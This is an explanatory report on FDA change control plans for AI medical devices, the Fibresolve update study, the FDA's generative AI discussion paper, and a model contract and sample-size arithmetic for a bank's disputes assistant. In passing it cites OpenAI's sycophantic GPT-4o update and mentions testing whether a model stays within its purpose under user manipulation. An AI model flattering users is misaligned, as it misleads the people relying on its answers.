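| Update procedures | How the new version will reach users, what they will learn about it and how the manufacturer will monitor it | Install between patients, update the instructions and track missed emergencies |

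Keeping the test data separate matters because a model can memorise details of the patients it was trained on and then look more accurate than it is. The FDA says test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. It also asks manufacturers that reuse test data how they will prevent bias, since developers can tune a model to a test they know.

The manufacturer should also compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, so that small declines don't add up to a large one. Suppose the monitor detects 90% of emergencies, and each update may lower that rate by up to 2 percentage points. After five updates, the rate could fall to 80% even though each version passed the comparison with the one before it. If the same limit also applies to the comparison with the original, a second 2-point drop would fail because the total drop would be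 4 points.

### The impact assessment

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer discusses the benefits and risks of each change, including possible harm and bias, and explains how the protocol's tests address the risks. The manufacturer also considers how the changes affect one another and the combined effect of making them all. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update shows why combined effects matter.

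The manufacturer writes the impact assessment before the new versions exist, so it is a prediction and weaker evidence than the tests. The FDA also asks for plans to test the whole device after each change and after the changes are combined. A monitor with fewer false alarms might change how quickly nurses respond to the remaining alarms, which a test on stored patient records wouldn't show. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider whether testing on stored records is enough or whether users need to try the changed device.

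### One allowed update and one disallowed update

In the allowed version of the patient-monitor example, the manufacturer collects data, retrains the model and tests it as the protocol requires. False alarms fall significantly, and the model's sensitivity (the share of emergencies it detects) stays within a preset "non-inferiority margin" of the original. The manufacturer updates the instructions, tells users, records the change and releases the updated model without a new submission.

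The FDA's example uses a letter for the margin, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the original monitor detects 90% of emergencies, the new version detects 89% in the test, and the margin is 3 points. If the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.5 to +0.5 points, the new version passes because even the low end is within the margin. If a smaller test finds the same 1-point loss but the interval runs from −4 to +2 points, the new version fails because the test can't rule out a loss greater than 3 points. A manufacturer therefore can't make a change easier to pass by testing it on fewer patients.

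In the disallowed version, the retrained model detects instability and gives false alarms at the same rates as before. But the manufacturer notices that it can now predict instability before it begins, and wants to add this to the indications for use. The plan has no methods or criteria for testing predictions, so the manufacturer must make a new submission.

The plan didn't predict this emergent capability, but it did prevent the manufacturer from selling the monitor for the new purpose without a review. The example doesn't settle whether the manufacturer could release the retrained model without advertising the new ability. This matters because nurses might notice that some alarms come early and start treating them as predictions.

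### Failed tests and departures from the plan

The FDA wants the protocol to state that if a change fails its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer can't fix the problem, the manufacturer will record the failure and not release the change. Users keep the version they have. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, presumably something like a corrupted data file. This exception is reasonable but open to abuse, since every retest gives a poor model another chance to pass by luck. A model with a 5% chance of wrongly passing one test has about a 23% chance of passing at least one of five.

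A manufacturer can also depart from its plan by making a permitted change in the wrong way. In one of the FDA's examples, a company that makes software for choosing ventilator settings retrains its model for a group of patients named in its plan, but has to establish the correct answers by a different method from the one in its protocol. The company needs a new submission because of the different method, even though the plan permits the change.

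If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device would generally be "adulterated and misbranded", and selling such a device across state lines is illegal. The FDA can seize devices or ask a court for an injunction. A manufacturer may still skip a planned change or make it through an ordinary submission instead.

The manufacturer usually can't loosen the plan on its own either. The FDA expects most changes to a plan to need a new submission, because they would generally affect safety or effectiveness significantly. If the patient monitor misses its 3-point margin, the manufacturer can't simply widen the margin to 5 points and release the update.

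### What users learn about a change

The FDA says the labelling, which includes the instructions for use, should explain that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan. Users should know that updates may change the device's performance, its inputs or how they should use it. The FDA recommends that the labelling be revised after an update to describe the change, the data behind it, the evidence for it and the device's current performance. Manufacturers should not describe planned improvements as though users already had them.

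The FDA also recommends that the public summary of its decision include the planned changes, test methods and performance requirements, except for trade secrets. A hospital can therefore learn how a device may change, and what each change must achieve, before buying it. This is more useful than a vendor's promise to announce "material" updates.

Users have less control over whether to accept an update. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider whether users will be able to read the new labelling first or opt out, and whether there will be a way to return to the previous version. This does not give hospitals a right to any of these options, so a hospital that wants to stay on the old version should ask for that right in its contract.

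### Continuous learning and changes for one site

A plan can cover a device whose software updates its own model, which the FDA calls continuous learning. The FDA acknowledges that automatic changes are more complex and suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" on what the software may change. For example, a patient monitor might adjust its alarm threshold within a fixed range and reject any adjustment that fails an automatic test.

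Automatic updates can still miss changes that a person might notice. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer found the monitor's new predictive ability because someone noticed it. Software that only compares results with preset thresholds would probably have released the new model without anyone knowing about that ability. The FDA encourages manufacturers to discuss automatic updates with it before applying for authorisation. FDA staff gave the same advice about generative AI in a webinar, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The guidance covers generative AI but makes no specific recommendations about it.

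Manufacturers can also plan different changes for different hospitals. They have to explain which local conditions justify a separate version, and the labelling should include information about site-specific changes. In the allowed version of the ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains its model for patients with a particular disorder and updates the software only at the relevant sites.

Local versions can suit a hospital's patients better, but good results with one hospital's version are weaker evidence that another hospital's version will work. A small hospital may also have too few patients with the disorder to test its version thoroughly. A buyer should therefore ask for results from the version it will receive.

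### The Fibresolve update

Fibresolve, a device made by the California company IMVARIA, has changed under an authorised plan. It analyses computed tomography (CT) scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors have to distinguish IPF from more than 200 related diseases, and when scans are inconclusive, patients may need a surgical biopsy, which can cause serious complications. The FDA authorised Fibresolve and its plan through the De Novo route in 2024.

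*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version. The original model used only the CT scan. Version 2 combines the original model with a new one that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can forcibly breathe out after a full breath. If any of these details is missing, the software uses version 1. The change fits the guidance well, since the FDA gives age as an example of an input a manufacturer could add.

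The team trained the new model on the same patients as version 1, then tested both versions on 300 other patients from two US centres, 83 of whom had IPF. For 95% of the test patients, doctors had surgical tissue to support the final diagnosis, so the team could compare the software's answers with a fairly reliable standard.

Version 2 had to meet the same endpoints as version 1. It had to identify more than 30% of IPF patients (sensitivity) and correctly rule out more than 80% of other patients (specificity). The protocol also set a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points for the comparison with version 1.

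| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 300 patients | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity, all 300 patients | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |
| Sensitivity, 137 patients with high-quality scans | 55.0% | 57.5% | +2.5 |
| Specificity, 137 patients with high-quality scans | 82.5% | 84.5% | +2.0 |

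Version 2 passed. Even the low ends of the confidence intervals across all 300 patients were well within the 10-point margin. This is good evidence that the update didn't make Fibresolve much worse, but weak evidence that it made Fibresolve better.

The two versions disagreed about only 10 of the 300 patients. The published percentages imply that version 2 was right in eight of these cases and version 1 in two. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time. The study's own comparison gives a p-value of 1.00, apparently because it compares how often each version diagnosed IPF (63 times for both) rather than how often each was right.

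The 10-point margin was also generous for a device whose first version identified only 41% of IPF patients. In a large enough study, a new version that identified 32% could have passed, even though it would have missed more than a fifth of the cases that version 1 caught. How well a plan protects patients depends on its thresholds, so a hospital reading the public summary should check the margin as well as the result.

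The study is less informative about particular groups of patients. Both versions identified only 11.8% of IPF patients whose lung function was well preserved, so the extra information didn't help detect the mild cases that are hardest to see on a scan. The protocol required the team to check that version 2 was non-inferior in subgroups before deployment. But Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe their subgroup results as exploratory, and some groups were so small that a decline in performance could have gone unnoticed.

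The 300 test patients were the same ones IMVARIA had used to validate version 1, which made the comparison fairer because neither version had an easier group. However, the team already knew how version 1 had performed on these patients, and the FDA's question about reused test data concerns this situation. The patients' records also date from 2005 to 2018, so the test doesn't measure how version 2 performs with the newest scanners. The researchers acknowledge that their study isn't a new independent validation.

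The researchers, whose affiliations include IMVARIA, the University of California, Los Angeles, and Ahfad University in Sudan, write that they developed Fibresolve. The study is therefore largely a manufacturer's test of its own product. The preset criteria help because the team couldn't choose a more favorable margin after seeing the results.

### Control over the change itself

A hospital's vendor review of IMVARIA might cover the company's finances, security and handling of patients' scans. As in the furniture shop's case, all of that could have stayed the same when version 2 replaced version 1. The PCCP governed the replacement. If version 2 had failed the plan's criteria, IMVARIA would have had to withhold it from users, even if no hospital had known it existed.

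The manufacturer tests each change, decides whether it has passed and keeps the records. The FDA doesn't check the results before release. If the manufacturer later applies to make a different change, it summarises the earlier updates, but the FDA doesn't intend to review again whether they were adequate. Hospitals therefore still rely on the manufacturer's honesty and competence. However, the FDA has approved the pass mark in advance, and a manufacturer that ignores it is selling an illegal device.

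## What the medical device experience shows for general-purpose AI

Few AI medical devices have a change control plan. In *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, Eglovitch (2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found a much higher share for 2024 alone, with plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%).

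The two teams looked at different years, and Dabek's team searched FDA databases while Almarie and colleagues read the FDA's public summaries by hand. The difference in years can't explain the whole gap. If both counts were right, only 15 of the 626 devices from 2023 and 2025 (2.4%) would have had plans, which is hard to believe when the FDA finalised its guidance just before 2025 began. The teams probably also disagreed about which devices or plans to count. Even on the higher figure, five out of six AI devices had no plan.

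The low numbers are surprising because a plan can let a manufacturer avoid a 510(k) review when it updates a device. Almarie and colleagues found that the median review took 151 days, so avoiding one could allow the manufacturer to release its update about five months sooner. Dabek's team concluded that there must be "unidentified barriers", and Almarie and colleagues suspect that manufacturers are unsure how to meet the FDA's expectations. Some manufacturers may also have no changes in mind when they submit a device, or may not want to design tests for a second version before selling the first.

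### What buyers can learn from published plans

Dabek's team also checked what was reported about each of the 43 plans. They found a list of modifications for 90%, a testing protocol for 83%, a way of notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. All four were reported for 72%, or about 31 plans. An unreported item may still be in the plan that the FDA authorised, but hospitals can't use it to compare products.

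Hospitals may also struggle to find out how well the original device worked. Of the 168 summaries that Almarie and colleagues read, 49 gave both sensitivity and specificity. These measures may not suit some of the other devices, such as those that improve images. But a buyer who doesn't know how accurate a diagnostic device is now can't learn much from a promise that the next version will be "no worse".

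Among the plans that described how users would learn of an update, 70% used revised labelling or instructions. A third used a message in the product, 30% used direct correspondence and 18% used release notes. Just over half combined two or more methods. A bank negotiating with an AI vendor should ask for direct notice, since staff are unlikely to reread the instructions for a product they use every day.

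### Accuracy, outcomes and recalls

These studies show how common the plans are, but not whether they help patients. The Fibresolve study covers an update made under a plan, but Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues measured diagnostic accuracy and didn't follow patients to see whether the new version spared anyone a biopsy or led to earlier treatment.

Recalls would be a useful measure of harm, but 43 devices with plans are too few for a firm comparison. If 5% of ordinary AI devices were recalled within some period, we would expect about two recalls among the 43, or about four if the plans doubled the risk. A difference that small could easily be chance. Manufacturers that write plans may also be more careful than others, and some may not have used their plans yet. The case for these plans therefore rests mainly on their design and on evidence about accuracy.

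### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

The FDA has started to consider how its approach could work for generative AI. On 18 August 2026 it released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The FDA says on its web page that the paper is not guidance, changes no policy and doesn't address whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

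Formal FDA policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm notes that the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI also came years before the related guidance. In the meantime, the FDA made policy case by case, and the first change control plans appeared as early as 2020.

The FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently a product acts and how much harm a wrong answer could cause, much as the OCC suggests for banks. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while telling a patient how to adjust an insulin dose is high risk, even though both are only advice. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't necessarily make the advice less directive.

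Generative AI is harder to test than a device with a fixed set of outputs. The FDA acknowledged that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test, MedTech Dive reports, so it is considering an approach loosely based on how doctors qualify. A manufacturer would first run benchmarks on up to ten areas of competence, such as recognising an emergency, admitting uncertainty, and staying within the product's purpose when a user tries to manipulate it. The manufacturer would then confirm the results in realistic conditions, possibly through "shadow deployment", in which the product runs in a working clinic but nobody uses its answers to treat patients.

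The manufacturer would set the scoring rules and acceptance criteria before testing. After a change to the model, prompts, retrieval or filters, it could repeat the benchmarks and compare the results with the originals. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that change control plans may help with some of these changes, but that the FDA recognises changes to generative AI can be hard to specify fully in advance.

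In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) objects that the FDA doesn't discuss how manufacturers should work out the product requirements that acceptance criteria are based on. This is a serious gap, because a manufacturer can repeat a test perfectly and still learn little if nobody has decided what answer is good enough.

### More monitoring in exchange for less certainty

The FDA also asks whether it should sometimes accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device before release if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. The manufacturer might repeat its benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real answers, or watch for falling performance. These checks would also help with a problem Lenz raises: the FDA's quality rules require new verification after a design change, but performance can drift without any distinct change to trigger that verification.

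Innolitics supports the exchange because a study before release covers one version and one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. The firm sells regulatory and engineering services to device manufacturers and has lobbied the FDA for this policy since 2024, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its argument is still good for common, minor errors, which monitoring can find quickly.

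The argument is weaker for rare and serious errors. Suppose a product has 10,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 1,000. Clinicians who review 100 conversations a month would find one example every ten months on average, and by then about 100 patients would have received such advice. Lenz also doubts that the FDA will accept the exchange in practice. Its device centre has allowed for something similar in past guidance, but in her experience has been reluctant to use it.

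### When the model's developer makes the change

The part of the paper most relevant to buyers of AI outside medicine is about changes that the device manufacturer didn't make. Suppose a manufacturer sells an insulin adviser that calls another firm's hosted model by an alias. The manufacturer's change control plan requires a test before any new model reaches patients, but if the other firm points the alias to a new model overnight, the manufacturer can't run the test first.

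Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the controls the FDA is considering for changes to generative AI devices. These range from requiring the manufacturer to record a change in its own quality management system to requiring it to get FDA authorisation before it makes the change. The stricter option would work for the insulin adviser only if the manufacturer could keep the model unchanged while the FDA decided.

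The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes by a model's developer, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. In 2024, Innolitics proposed one such control to the FDA, which was to run a standard performance test every night to catch unexpected model changes by a cloud provider. If a change is large enough for the test to detect, nightly testing would limit exposure to about a day. A small decline could take much longer to find, for the same statistical reasons that limit the bank's tests of its assistant.

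### Confidential files about foundation models

A manufacturer that rents a model may also know too little about it to complete an FDA submission. To solve this, the FDA has proposed a Foundation Model Device Master File, through which a model developer could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about its model. The developer could then allow particular manufacturers to refer to the file. FDA reviewers could read it while assessing a device, but the developer wouldn't have to show it to the manufacturer.

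According to Hall Render, a file might describe the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures, its safeguards and its results on health-related benchmarks. It might also include commitments about updates. Many manufacturers could use one file, so the developer wouldn't have to answer the same questions repeatedly.

The file wouldn't authorise the model for medical use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that each manufacturer would still have to show independently that its device is safe and effective. The file might not solve the problem of updates either, because information about one version could be out of date for the next. In its question about the files, the FDA mentions that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A developer whose main customers are programmers and offices may not think the medical market is worth the effort.

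Banks could use something similar, because many vendors can't answer questions about the models they rent. But a master file depends on a trusted expert who reads the confidential material and can refuse the product. A bank's examiners don't approve each AI product before the bank buys it. An assessor working for a group of banks could perhaps read the material, and the banks could agree not to buy products from developers that refused to cooperate.

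### Reactions to the paper

The public sent the FDA more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the commenters included patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argue that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them. A hospital can't investigate how a model was trained. But "the company that makes the tool" could mean the device manufacturer or the firm that supplies its model, and each may lack information that the other has. Under the FDA's current position, the manufacturer is responsible for the finished device,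 so a hospital at least knows whom to contact.

The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers and foundation model providers, broadly supports the FDA's two measures of risk. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it asks for clear criteria and worked examples, since two manufacturers might otherwise rate similar products differently. It also warns that abrupt category boundaries could lead companies to design products around the boundary instead of the risk. Finally, it wants the FDA to test specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, rather than general "competency". This would suit change control plans, because specific tasks would be easier to retest after an update.

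Views had already divided along similar lines when the FDA asked how to track the real-world performance of AI devices. It received over 100 comments. Healthcare Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting after release, while device companies asked the FDA to use its existing frameworks and add no new requirements. The companies' position resembles that of the US bank regulators, although the companies would also bear the cost of any new rules.

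### Planned changes under European law

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar idea. Providers of high-risk AI systems must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, and repeat it after a "substantial modification". *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that later changes are exempt if the provider defined them during the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

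The Act doesn't specify how much detail the provider must give. One provider might write that it will retrain its model every six months on data from the same five hospitals and release the result only if sensitivity stays above 90%, while another might write that it will "periodically improve performance". The second provider could more easily argue that its plan satisfies the Act than persuade the FDA, which would probably reject it. Principles that the FDA published with the Canadian and British regulators in 2023 call for clearly defined, verifiable changes.

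A manufacturer of AI medical devices in Europe must also follow the EU's device law, which has no direct equivalent of the Act's "substantial modification". The same update could therefore raise a different legal question under each law. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of the device law that would include predetermined change control plans.

Critics of planned-change rules object that only foreseeable changes can qualify. A manufacturer can foresee retraining a model on data from new patients, but not easily that its supplier will withdraw the model or that the replacement will be able to read X-rays. The restriction protects patients, because a regulator can't sensibly approve a change that nobody has described. However, plans are therefore least likely to cover the changes that most worry customers of hosted models.

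### How far the comparison holds

Change control plans suit devices such as Fibresolve because these devices meet four conditions that general-purpose AI often doesn't. The bank's card-disputes assistant falls somewhere between such devices and general-purpose AI.

| Condition | Fibresolve | A general-purpose hosted model | The card-disputes assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defined use | Helps diagnose one lung disease | Almost any task that involves text | Explains the disputes process and drafts claims |
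| A measurable right answer | The patient's diagnosis, usually supported by tissue | Available for some tasks | Clear for filing deadlines, less so for fair advice |
| Control over updates | The manufacturer decides | The developer decides, and customers can sometimes delay | The developer controls the model and the vendor controls the rest |
| Legal power behind the pass mark | The FDA | Often none | The contract, along with general banking law |

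A single pass mark for a general-purpose model would make little sense, because an update might make it better at programming but worse at Spanish. The comparison with medical devices works much better for a product that uses the model for one job. The FDA similarly wants to evaluate the finished device instead of the foundation model alone.

Manufacturers can also design a product so that more of it has a defined use and a right answer. Innolitics describes an UpDoc product, cleared by the FDA in December 2025, in which a language model handles the conversation and a fixed protocol determines what happens. The vendor of the card-disputes assistant could likewise have ordinary software calculate each filing deadline and ask the model only to explain it. A new model might still garble the explanation, but it couldn't change the calculation, and the vendor could automatically compare the date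 in each reply with the correct one.

A defined use can be hard to preserve. Almarie and colleagues cite a review which found that companies described nearly a fifth of AI devices sold in the United States as having abilities outside their authorised uses. If companies do this with regulated devices, vendors of unregulated assistants probably will too. Customers also take conversations outside the defined use, for example by asking the disputes assistant whether to sue the merchant.

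When an answer can't be marked simply right or wrong, the FDA suggests comparing it with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with a typical clinician's answer. The bank could ask three experienced employees to judge whether the assistant treated a customer fairly, and compare the assistant's results with a typical employee's. This would be slow, but it would stop the bank from expecting the assistant to be perfect when its own staff also make mistakes.

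Control over updates is the hardest condition to reproduce, because the bank can use a pinned snapshot only until the developer retires it. Manufacturers of generative AI devices face the same problem, which is why the FDA is asking the public for ideas. Medicine doesn't yet have a proven solution for the bank to copy.

The bank also lacks the FDA's power to have a device seized. If the vendor breaks its promise, the bank can claim compensation or leave. But the bank could do better than the FDA in one respect, by requiring the vendor to show it the test results before each switch.

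### A contract term for the card-disputes assistant

A contract can follow the structure of a change control plan, with the bank setting the pass mark. The term below assumes that the vendor uses a pinned snapshot and that the bank can access both the old and new versions during the notice period.

| Part | What the vendor and bank agree |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | A newer snapshot from the same developer, or edits to the system prompt, filters and retrieval sources. A different developer, a new type of input or a new power, such as issuing credits, needs a fresh review |
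| Test set | 1,100 questions about filing deadlines, drawn from recent disputes. The bank chooses them and doesn't show them to the vendor beforehand. It also runs 300 conversations with customers who have valid claims |
| Threshold | The test must rule out a fall in accuracy of 2 percentage points or more, compared with both the current version and the one the bank first approved. The assistant must not discourage any of the 300 valid claims |
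| Notice | 30 days before the change. For an urgent security fix, the vendor may give notice up to 24 hours afterwards, and the bank then runs the tests |
| Rollback | The vendor keeps the old version ready for 60 days after the switch, as long as the developer still offers it, and restores it within one working day if the bank asks |
| Failure | The vendor doesn't switch. If the old version is no longer available, bank staff take over disputes and the bank may end the contract without a penalty |

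Under the list of permitted changes, an unexpected ability, such as reading photographs, stays switched off until the bank has reviewed it. The comparison with the first approved version guards against gradual decline, as it does in the FDA's plans. Once the developer retires that version, the bank can't put new questions to it, so the bank should keep the version's recorded answers to a reserved set of questions and compare against those.

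### How many questions the test needs

Enforcing the 2-point threshold takes a large test. Suppose the old version answers 95% of deadline questions correctly, and the bank wants to show that the new version isn't worse by 2 points or more. It accepts a 2.5% chance of passing a version that really is 2 points worse. It also wants a 90% chance of passing a version that is exactly as good as the old one, so that it doesn't often reject harmless updates.

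If the bank gives each version a different random set of questions, the number it needs per version is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 2.5% risk of wrongly passing a worse version, and the 1.28 to the 90% chance of passing an equal one. The term 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 measures how much chance affects the comparison of two versions that are each right 95% of the time. The number of questions grows quickly as the permitted fall gets smaller, because the formula divides by the square of that fall, 0.02². The result is about 2,500 questions per version, or 5,000 in total.

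With 2,500 questions for each version, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.62 points. The bank passes the new version if the observed fall plus 1.96 standard errors (about 1.21 points) is less than 2 points, so the observed fall must be less than about 0.79 points. A new version that is as accurate as the old one will pass about nine times in ten.

The bank's original 200 conversations would be far too few. The standard error would be about 2.2 points, so the new version would have to score about 2.3 points *higher* than the old one to pass. An equally good version would pass only about 15% of the time, so the bank would reject most good updates and would soon be under pressure to ignore the test.

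The bank can often use fewer questions by giving both versions the same ones. Some questions are harder than others, and with separate samples one version may get more of the hard ones by luck. When both answer the same questions, that source of luck disappears. Questions that both versions get right, or that both get wrong, show no difference between them. Only the questions on which one is right and the other wrong affect the result. If *d* is the share of such questions and the versions are equally accurate, the number needed is approximately:

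*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)² × *d* / 0.02²

| Share of questions that only one version gets right (*d*) | Questions needed, each put to both versions |
|---|---|
| 3% | About 790 |
| 4% | About 1,050 |
| 6% | About 1,580 |
| 9.5% | About 2,500 |

The last row shows what the bank would expect if the two versions made unrelated mistakes. Even in that case, it would write 2,500 questions instead of 5,000, although it would still have to mark 5,000 answers. Related versions often make the same mistakes, so the true figure may be lower. For example, the two versions of Fibresolve differed in this way on 10 of 300 patients, or 3.3%. A new foundation model may differ more from its predecessor, and random variation in the replies adds to the disagreement. The bank can run a small trial first to estimate *d*.

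The contract's figure of 1,100 questions is based on a *d* of about 4%. Suppose the vendor proposes a new snapshot, and 26 answers go from right to wrong while 20 go from wrong to right. The new version gets 6 fewer questions right, a drop in accuracy of about 0.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the change is about −1.8 to +0.7 points, so the new version passes this part of the test because the low end is above −2. If 36 answers had gone from right to wrong and 18 from wrong to right, the interval would have been about −2.9 to −0.3, and the vendor would have had to keep the old version.

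For each update, the bank can draw new questions from recent disputes during the notice period and put them to both the old and new versions. Reusing the same questions for every update could let the vendor tune the assistant to them. The comparison requires the old version, which is a good reason for the bank to insist that it stay available during testing.

At three minutes per answer, marking 1,100 questions for both versions would take 110 hours, so the bank would need software to do most of the marking. Software could realistically mark the answers about filing deadlines, because it can calculate the correct date. Staff would still have to read the 300 conversations about valid claims, which would take another 15 hours for the new version.

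A small bank could instead accept a wider margin. Doubling it to 4 points cuts the number of questions to a quarter, or about 260 at the same level of disagreement. But if the assistant answers 10,000 deadline questions a month, a fall in accuracy of just under 4 points would give almost 400 more customers the wrong date, compared with almost 200 with a 2-point margin.
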